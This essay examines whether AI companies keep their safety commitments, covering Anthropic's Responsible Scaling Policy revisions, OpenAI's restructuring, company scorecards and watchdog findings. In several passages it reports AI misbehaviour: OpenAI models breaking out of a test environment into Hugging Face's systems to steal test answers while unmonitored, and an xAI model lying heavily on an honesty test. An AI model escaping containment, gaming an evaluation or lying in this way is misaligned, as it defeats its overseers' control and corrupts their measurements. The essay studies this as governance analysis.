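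## Stated intent: missions, policies and promises

The FTC had a fairly easy case against Everalbum because the company had plainly told its customers that it would delete their pictures. AI companies' statements about their future conduct are often harder to interpret. A chief executive might tell an interviewer that safety comes first, while the company's website has a safety policy with a version number and a note that it may change. Anyone checking whether the company kept its word has to work out what kind of commitment it made.

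### From forecasts to legal duties

Suppose the hospital had asked Calder's founders, before the sale, what would happen to its notes. They might have said they expected automatic deletion to be working by the spring. That is a forecast, and it entitles the hospital only to an honest reading of the evidence. If the software isn't ready by then, the founders were wrong, but they haven't broken a commitment. Or they might have said they intended to delete notes after thirty days. That is a declared intention, and it tells the hospital what they currently plan. People may change their minds, so dropping the plan is not wrong in itself. But it is wrong to lie about the plan, or to keep quiet after dropping it when they know the hospital is relying on it.

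Calder's thirty-day rule is a policy, a rule that an organisation publishes and follows until it publishes a different one. While the rule stands, the hospital can expect Calder to apply it to every note, including the commercially interesting ones. Calder would break the policy by keeping a note for forty days, but not by changing the limit to forty days, provided it announces the change first and applies it only to notes that arrive afterwards. Still, a hospital that chose Calder for its thirty-day rule would have reason to feel let down by such a change.

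If the founders had promised the hospital deletion, they could not have changed the rule just by announcing a new one. The hospital would have had a claim that only it could waive, so Calder would have had to ask. A company that breaks a promise for a good reason still owes an explanation and perhaps compensation, and one that breaks it for convenience betrays whoever it made the promise to. A contract or statute can turn such a claim into a legal duty by giving somebody the power to make Calder comply or pay, even if nobody at Calder cares about the notes any more. Who holds that power matters a good deal, because patients are not parties to the hospital's contract and the Prismall case suggests they can do little for themselves.

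The wording of a statement does not reliably show whether it is a mission, a policy or a promise. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed itself to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The commitment sounds like a promise. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned, and it left the details to be negotiated when the time came, so it is hard to imagine how anyone could show that OpenAI had broken it. Staff can also make a policy more like a promise. If Calder's salesman assures the hospital that the thirty-day policy will never change, he has come close to promising it, whatever the lawyers wrote on the website.

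### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, came out in September 2023 and consisted mainly of if-then commitments. If a model could do certain dangerous things, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place, and it would pause if it could not do so in time. This version grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), defining ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in some detail and leaving ASL-4 and beyond largely blank. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

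The policy had an escape clause from the start. Williams and Freund trace how it changed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In version 1, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was building more powerful AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could itself help to prevent it. Version 2, from October 2024, set a much lower bar. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then invest significantly in pressing the American government to regulate. Anthropic put the clause in a footnote, and many readers of the policy seem to have missed it or thought it unimportant.

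The policy did change what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model posed little biological risk, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers for dangerous material and block it. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop them. They needed work from many departments and sometimes blocked innocent customers.

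Anthropic also sometimes fell short of its own rules. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days past its three-month deadline, and the new version of its policy lengthened the interval to six months. The lapse was trivial and the explanation was sensible, because rushed tests are worse. It is also a small example of how a company that writes its own rules can loosen one after missing it.

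Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic also stopped specifying safeguards for capabilities more than one step ahead. It turned its most demanding security standard, protecting a model's weights from theft by a state, into a recommendation for the whole industry, which it would argue for but no longer promised to follow alone. It also dropped its version 2.2 commitment that, once its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

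Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and undertook to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It also kept the officer who oversees the policy, the anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on its main procedures. The largest additions were a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic expressly declines to call hard commitments. Every three to six months, Anthropic sets out in a Risk Report how dangerous it thinks its models are, including some that it uses only internally, and why it is going ahead. Outside experts review the report in certain circumstances. Anthropic would also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at similar cost.

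In April 2026, Anthropic stated explicitly in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Most later changes have been small. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as the current version.

### Whether people were entitled to rely on it

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and has defended it at length. He helped to invent this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He now works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is well informed but not neutral. He says he always expected such policies to change fundamentally, as new kinds of project do. He says they were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards, to try out rules that governments might adopt, and to build agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause by one company was never a central aim. METR had suggested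 escape clauses in its original proposal, although a company that used one was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was carrying on unsafely.

Karnofsky also thinks a lone pause would have been a mistake, because less careful developers would have taken the lead. This argument is also raised as an objection to precaution. Anthropic relies on it too, though its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen".

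He argues that the old thresholds gave everyone applying them a reason to find that a model hadn't crossed one. He saw no plausible way to protect Anthropic's weights against state-backed thieves within a couple of years without stopping development or coming close to it, so declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could halt the company. The tests were vague enough to let people avoid that finding. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but slower laboratory trials haven't shown that it is high. Even honest researchers can let the company's interests strongly influence how they read such evidence.

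This is persuasive, but it supports another remedy at least as well. A driving school that tests its own pupils has a reason to be lenient, and the usual remedy is an outside examiner. Anthropic could have kept the commitment to pause and let an outside body decide when a model met the conditions for one. Karnofsky could reply that no such body was ready in early 2026, and that a pause would still have been a bad idea, whoever ordered it.

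Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the AI safety community debates, takes the other side. He says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, like Ulysses tied to the mast. He had asked them whether Anthropic had broken an implied promise not to speed up the race for more capable models. By his account, they answered that any such promise was vague, but that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold them to it. He thinks that if the policy had always depended on what rivals did, they should have told him so. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz has also argued that people relied on what staff had told them was binding, and others have said that people chose jobs on that basis. Karnofsky allows that there is probably some truth in this, but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to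 whom.

Habryka's evidence is his memory of private conversations, and Karnofsky is right to ask for more. But Anthropic's own later description supports the critics' reading. In explaining why it dropped the old commitment, Anthropic says in version 3.4 that the policy had committed it to reducing risks "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Habryka also understood the commitment as unconditional. That reading is hard to square with the escape clause in version 2, which Anthropic's defenders cite to argue that nobody should feel misled.

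The answer probably differs from person to person. Anthropic at worst let the general public down, since it had always described the policy as open to revision and it revised it openly, with reasons. Someone has a stronger complaint if she took a job or defended the company in public because an employee had told her the pause was binding. The employee offered her Anthropic's reliability as a reason to act, which on Clark's account creates an obligation, and a footnote she was never shown does not cancel it.

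Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later changed their minds. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return, and that Anthropic mostly assesses itself. They also say that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. But on balance, they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain a commitment it won't follow. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. That makes the change less of a loss, but it also means that for more than two years Anthropic gained a good deal of trust from a policy that experts did not expect it to follow.

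### Whether a right to revise empties a commitment

The value of a revisable commitment depends on how long a change takes, who else has to agree, and whether the new rule can apply to a case that has already come up. Habryka argues that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes, but this goes too far as a general claim. Someone who can rewrite her diet only on Sundays is still on a diet for the rest of the week, unlike someone who can rewrite it whenever she is offered cake.

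Anthropic's policy did fairly well on openness, since the company publishes each version with a log of the changes. It did less well on agreement, because the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic had set up, and no outsider had a veto. Anthropic also did not have to wait, say, a year between announcing a weaker rule and relying on it. California's law SB 53 has since required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which Anthropic does through a separate compliance document. A developer may still rewrite its framework, but it must publish the new version and justify the change.

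Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was restructuring the policy before its models reached the higher levels. It did so with little time to spare. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, with AI plausibly contributing substantially. It corresponds roughly to the highest research threshold in version 2.2, at which people inside the company had understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves.

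The match is not exact, because the current policy counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects, and the company based its finding on future models. The day before, it had published its view that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The judgement is also a close one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2, and most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. This illustrates Karnofsky's point about pressure well, because if a company has to stop at 2, it matters a great deal who calculates the figure.

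Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to find much better security, pause, or use the escape clause. It would probably have used the clause, since its rivals had no such security either. So the public may have lost an announcement in February more than a pause. In that announcement, Anthropic would have admitted that it was continuing without safeguards it considered necessary, and pressed the government to act. The Risk Reports are supposed to describe such gaps, and could serve much the same purpose if Anthropic is frank in them. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development, pursue ambitious security research, and systematically test how its models behave.

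Three weeks later, Anthropic announced a partial pause anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic's defenders can fairly cite this as evidence that a company may do voluntarily what it has declined to bind itself to do. But the old commitment covered training as well as release, and outsiders cannot plan around the new pause because Anthropic can end it at any time without breaking its word. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a statement of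 intent, and only Anthropic's leaders can judge whether its condition has been met.

The Roadmap goals are a different argument for modest statements, because Anthropic has met some of them early even though they are explicitly not binding. One goal was to build, by January 2027, an automated system that finds ways around Anthropic's bioweapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October 2026. But a company is more likely to meet goals that it chose because it thought it could meet them, whereas the pause commitment was valuable because it covered a situation in which Anthropic would not want to keep it.

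### OpenAI's mission and Musk v. Altman

OpenAI's founders set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". American charities must use their assets for their stated purposes, so this statement was the basis of a legal duty, whereas on an ordinary company's website it would only have been a declared intention. State attorneys general enforce such duties, but donors can do so only in limited circumstances and members of the public generally cannot.

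OpenAI needed money for computing power to pursue its mission, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 it announced a plan under which the non-profit would have kept a stake in the business but given up control. It abandoned the plan to give up control in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under a compromise completed that October, the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the business and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors.

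The attorneys general allowed this on conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety committee can order the company to hold back a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow its release. The committee's chair may observe the company's board but not sit on it, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

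OpenAI defends these changes by arguing that a charity without computing power could not have had much influence on AI, and that the foundation now owns a stake that was worth about $130 billion on paper at the time of the deal. Critics answer that under the old cap, any excess profits would have gone to the charity, and that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely supervise themselves. The critics seem right about the overlap, which is the weakest part of the arrangement. But the December 2024 plan would have been worse for the mission, and OpenAI dropped it mainly because two officials outside the company had the legal power to object.

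Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to enforce its mission. He argued that Sam Altman and others had taken money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business for private gain. OpenAI replied that Musk had favoured a for-profit structure in 2017, provided he controlled it, and that he was now suing as the owner of a rival AI company. The case came to trial in 2026, and in May an advisory jury, whose findings do not bind the judge, decided that Musk had brought his claims too late.

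The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. If an appeal court disagreed about the timing, someone would still have to decide the rest of the case. Time limits are a particular problem for complaints about a mission, because organisations seldom abandon one all at once. OpenAI added a subsidiary, then larger investors, then a new legal form. A donor who sues at the first step has little evidence, but by the time the direction is obvious, the time limit may have expired.

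### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from early on and was never a charity. Its stated purpose is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. But experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

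In practice, the legal form does more to widen directors' discretion than to give the public legal rights. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in the same article, uses Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. An ordinary board that distrusted Musk would still have had to accept his very high offer, whereas a public benefit corporation's board could have considered factors besides price. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for getting the balance wrong. A patient whose data the company misused, or a town harmed by one of its models, would need other legal grounds to sue.

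Much therefore depends on who chooses the directors. DeepMind's review panel had asked how a commitment could survive a change of leadership, and the Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023, is one attempt at an answer. It has places for five trustees, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says its structure is meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. They hold Class T shares, which carry no profits but let them elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the number of seats they fill was to grow over time. It is now four out of seven. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy also lets the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. However, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals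 who will really control Claude* (2026).

According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the structure became more complicated when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, expecting to keep about $117 billion from the offering. The seven founders now jointly hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, which normally lets them choose the three directors the Trust does not choose. New shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders on these matters, which protects the mission as long as the founders believe in it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, describes a further check on the Trust. If the trustees choose one particular director of their four, or remove that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can reject the decision and put it to an employee vote.

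The Trust can therefore be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders, and in a serious dispute the staff may decide who fills the seventh. This is presumably why Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its members in October 2026 were a global health expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and a physicist. Employees might defend the mission, since many joined because of it, but many also own shares.

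OpenAI's foundation has the stronger formal position because it can appoint and remove the whole board, and two attorneys general have its conditions in writing. But the two boards have mostly the same members, and the foundation's wealth depends on the company's share price. Anthropic's trustees are more financially independent of the company, but outsiders know less about the rules that bind them. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous reading of the company's charter, loops (2026) found no way for shareholders to override the Trust and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public that October.

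The Trust also has to use its power. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and by late October the trustees had not replaced him. That left a board of six, with three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders. Under the rules in force before the share sale, the chief executive broke any tie, as loops points out.

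## Later behaviour: how companies' conduct is scored

Boards, trustees and regulators can hold a company to its promises only if somebody can tell whether it kept them. Suppose a journalist wants to find out whether Calder, while its founders still ran it, deleted patients' notes after thirty days. She has to decide what counts as a note. Copies on backup drives probably count, but monthly totals probably don't. She also has to decide what evidence to accept. A log from the deletion software would be good evidence and a sentence on Calder's website would be weak, but the sentence may be all she can get. Finally, she has to decide what to record if Calder doesn't reply. A "no" would be unfair if Calder does delete the notes, a "yes" would be unsupported, and "unknown" may end up filling most of her spreadsheet. People who score AI companies face the same choices, and a good deal of a company's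 score depends on them.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting their weights, marking AI-made pictures and reporting what models can and cannot do. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

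In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the commitments' own words, and scored each company only on what it had published itself by the end of 2024, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, noting a source and a quotation, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

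OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. Wang and colleagues report an average of 52 per cent in the published version. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero.

One of the three indicators for weight protection concerns insider threats, such as employees who might steal or leak the weights. The companies had committed to "establishing a robust insider threat detection program", comparable to the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Wang and colleagues scored whether each company runs such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic got a yes because its scaling policy indicated that it had one, while OpenAI got a no because the team found no evidence of one. Salesforce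 sells insider threat detection to other businesses, but it also got a no because nothing showed that it used the service to protect its own AI. Palantir, a data-analysis company, got a yes by default because it did not seem to build frontier models.

The criterion omits the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, presumably because an outsider could judge neither. Anthropic therefore scored yes because it had written that a programme existed, and OpenAI scored no because the team could not find a similar sentence. OpenAI may well have had a programme, since it had good reason to protect something so valuable and some reason to keep the details from thieves. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had also promised only to do these things, not to publish the details. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that most companies could disclose more without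 weakening their security. That seems right, since Anthropic's sentence would not help a thief. Still, the 17 per cent is a better measure of how much companies had written about guarding their weights than of how well they guarded them.

Small decisions about who gets a point by default also change the results. The 17 per cent average counts Palantir as zero. Wang and colleagues elsewhere give an average of 23 per cent, which differs only because it credits Palantir. Companies did best on marking AI-made pictures and sound, averaging 92 per cent, but many got those points because their models made neither. Anthropic got four points this way. Without those four indicators, it would score 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent instead of 80.

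The scoring gives easy promises as much weight as hard ones. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum on AI safety, because they had all joined the same government consortium, and all 16 got a point for reporting what their models can do, which is also how they advertise them. Limiting access to model weights earns one point too, though it can mean changing how hundreds of engineers work. A company could therefore raise its score most easily by publishing a few more web pages. A point for something a company would have done anyway is also weak evidence that its promise made any difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they changed because of it.

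The two scorers agreed on 76 per cent of their initial answers. Roughly half of the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Even yes-or-no questions therefore required a lot of judgement. Much of the difficulty came from the commitments themselves. Meta got a yes on the commitment to protect children because of its partnerships with child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues had decided to give credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. That rule treats all the companies alike, but a yes under it does not show that children were safer.

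### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more openly on expert judgement. Its summer edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, journalism and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew about. The institute did not tell them how to weigh the indicators. It averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

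| Company | Overall grade | Score (top grade 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
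| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" here means how well a company has prepared to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The three leading companies got their worst grades for this and their best for sharing information. Because every domain counts equally, a company can partly offset a weak plan by being open about it. Outsiders need the information, so sharing it deserves some credit, but a user who wants to know how safe a company is will learn more from the separate grades.

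OpenAI's 83 per cent from Wang and colleagues and its C from the institute measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether OpenAI had published evidence of doing something that fitted each commitment, while the institute's reviewers asked whether what it did was good enough. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the top three in both rankings. Readers can probably put some weight on the order of the companies, but much less on the exact figures. OpenAI's 2.28 from the institute is just below the 2.3 for a C+, its grade in the previous edition, so a very small change could explain the fall.

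The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to a danger line. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat, in the February 2026 version of its policy, had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The finding that companies retreated is well supported, since anyone can compare the old and new texts. How much this should lower a company's grade is more debatable. The panel wants pauses that do not depend on what competitors do. Someone who agreed with Karnofsky that a lone pause would only help less careful developers could accept the same facts and give Anthropic a better grade.

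The index also concludes that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because the public messages of leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do not match what their companies do. Much of the evidence concerns lobbying. The reviewers criticise OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, changing its position on an Illinois bill within a month, and being connected to Leading the Future, a political fund. They contrast the public warnings of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with Google's record of being "largely uncooperative on policy". Hassabis does not run Google's lobbying, so his warnings may still be sincere. These mismatches are good evidence that a chief executive's call for regulation does not predict how the company will respond to a particular bill. They are weaker evidence about how carefully engineers test models, since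 a careful company can also think a bill is badly written.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it is not neutral. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's own survey. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI laws. None of this makes the grades wrong, and people who study these companies closely often have strong views about them. The institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so sceptics can grade the companies themselves. But it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so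 nobody outside can tell whether a C reflects general agreement or an average of very different opinions.

Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On accountability at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The treatment of missing evidence particularly affects Chinese companies, which work under binding rules and government standards and rarely publish voluntary frameworks of the American kind. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation but let them decide how much the regulation mattered. It left the security of model weights out of the index because companies disclose so little about it, whereas Wang and colleagues scored that lack of disclosure as zero.

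The institute says that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. An incident soon afterwards showed how much this can matter. OpenAI had the highest score for risk assessment, a C+, and reviewers praised the breadth of its tests. In July, two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. The index had noted a related weakness, that outsiders tested OpenAI's models only after a period of broad use inside the company, but a reader who looked only at the grade would have missed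 it.

### Evading, ignoring and changing the rules

Another approach is to check whether a company followed a particular rule in a particular release. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, does this for companies' safety frameworks. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts the group's findings by whether companies evade, ignore or change their rules. This approach produces no overall score, but readers can compare a rule's wording with the company's excuse.

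Her main example of evasion is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, describes it as the first launch the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was "activating the associated safeguards" although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project says these safeguards should have included protections against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put those protections in place. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law.

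OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the extra protections only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from tests and its internal experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was using indirect tests. Critics, including Encode's general counsel, replied that the wording was unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

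The Hugging Face breach made OpenAI's position look worse. The models involved had reportedly worked unaided for days, and the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, asked where the safeguards were now. But these models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the breach does not prove that OpenAI misjudged that model in February. The group's complaint about timing is stronger, because OpenAI explained how it interpreted the rule in the same report that announced the model it was releasing under that rule. If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI could have clarified it earlier, when it had less to gain from a particular interpretation.

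Gallagher's other case of evasion is an update to Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. The update scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. In its framework, Google promises to run new risk tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Google told the Midas Project that the existing tests applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. When asked again, Google said it had run additional tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety report, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

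She may be right, but the complaint does not depend on the inference. Google's rule is about performance, so it applies to a large improvement regardless of the underlying model. Google's second answer is better than its first. If Google did run the tests, it kept its promise to test but left the public without results for a week. That is still a failure of openness, but much less serious than releasing an untested model.

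The clearest breach came from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 it published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Honesty still matters in a coding model, because people ask it whether it has fixed a bug and a lie about that can do a lot of damage. The company's argument has some merit, since people don't ask a coding tool for its opinions, but xAI should have written any exemption for coding models into the framework.

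xAI later released another model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, with a score of 49 per cent. That kept to the rule, although a user would hardly notice the difference between 49 and 51. The example also shows an awkward side of precise commitments. Outsiders could catch xAI easily because it had published a number, which the institute's reviewers want every company to do. A company that promises only to make its models "appropriately honest" will never fail a check like this. Anyone who counts breaches without considering how demanding the rules are will tend to reward vagueness.

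Gallagher's main example of a company changing a rule is Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause. She adds that the separate document it uses to comply with SB 53 defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The law therefore makes Anthropic follow the weaker document, while its more detailed promises remain voluntary. Her point about checking is a good one, because an auditor could find Anthropic fully compliant with a document that requires little.

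OpenAI's changes in August are harder to classify. Its framework said it would "halt further development" of a model at the highest danger level, "Critical", until it had specified suitable safeguards. After the breach, several experts argued that its models had reached this level in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reported that OpenAI did not directly say whether they had. Johnston thought a plain reading pointed to "Critical", but admitted the definition was open to dispute because it required a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels".

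Three weeks later OpenAI said that its next model, Astra, might have reached the level. It paused some training for about two weeks, put its largest training run on hold, and announced that it was rewriting the framework. It also required new monitoring for its most capable training runs, which Constantin reports adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing they need. This episode is hard to score by counting kept and changed rules, because OpenAI was obeying a rule and replacing it at the same time. The monitoring is more informative. It is an example of costly conduct, meaning behaviour whose expense would probably have deterred a company less committed to its word. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing and very public failure, which gave it reasons to spend the money besides its commitment to safety.

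### Critics' case files

Some critics collect examples of broken promises instead of scoring companies. *Artificial Guarantees*, a short collection by the campaign group ControlAI, sets statements by Anthropic and OpenAI under "What They Say" next to conduct under "What They Do". It doesn't include the companies' replies or give a rule for choosing the examples. Some entries don't concern conduct. One contrasts Sam Altman's old warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later prediction that it will change the world less than people think. Altman may have changed his mind or been speaking to a different audience, but he didn't break a promise.

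Another entry says that Anthropic called for governments to create testing and auditing regimes and then lobbied against them in California. That criticism is fair but incomplete. In 2024 Anthropic opposed parts of SB 1047, a California bill that would have let the state act against careless developers before any harm occurred. It argued that AI safety did not yet have established practices for regulators to enforce. After obtaining most of the amendments it wanted, it wrote a mildly favourable letter about the final bill but did not formally support it. A year later it endorsed the weaker SB 53. The institute's reviewers, who considered the record up to June 2026, described its approach to policy as generally positive. Each of these judgements is based on real events, but any one of them alone would mislead a reader.

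Other critics have compiled much longer files on Anthropic, which are more useful partly because they include things a company would never volunteer in a survey. Until 2024, for example, Anthropic asked some departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. When this became public, a co-founder said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and regretted that some of the agreements had been unclear on the point. Neel Nanda replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to reveal its existence. Wang and colleagues could not have found this in Anthropic's own publications, and such agreements also silence the people best placed to correct a company's score.

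Critics who compared versions of Anthropic's scaling policy line by line found changes missing from its change log. One was the removal, in the October 2024 version, of a 2023 commitment to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause. In May 2025, shortly before releasing its first model under the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the requirement that those safeguards protect against theft by its own staff. Anthropic would have scored a yes on the insider-threat indicator both before and after that change.

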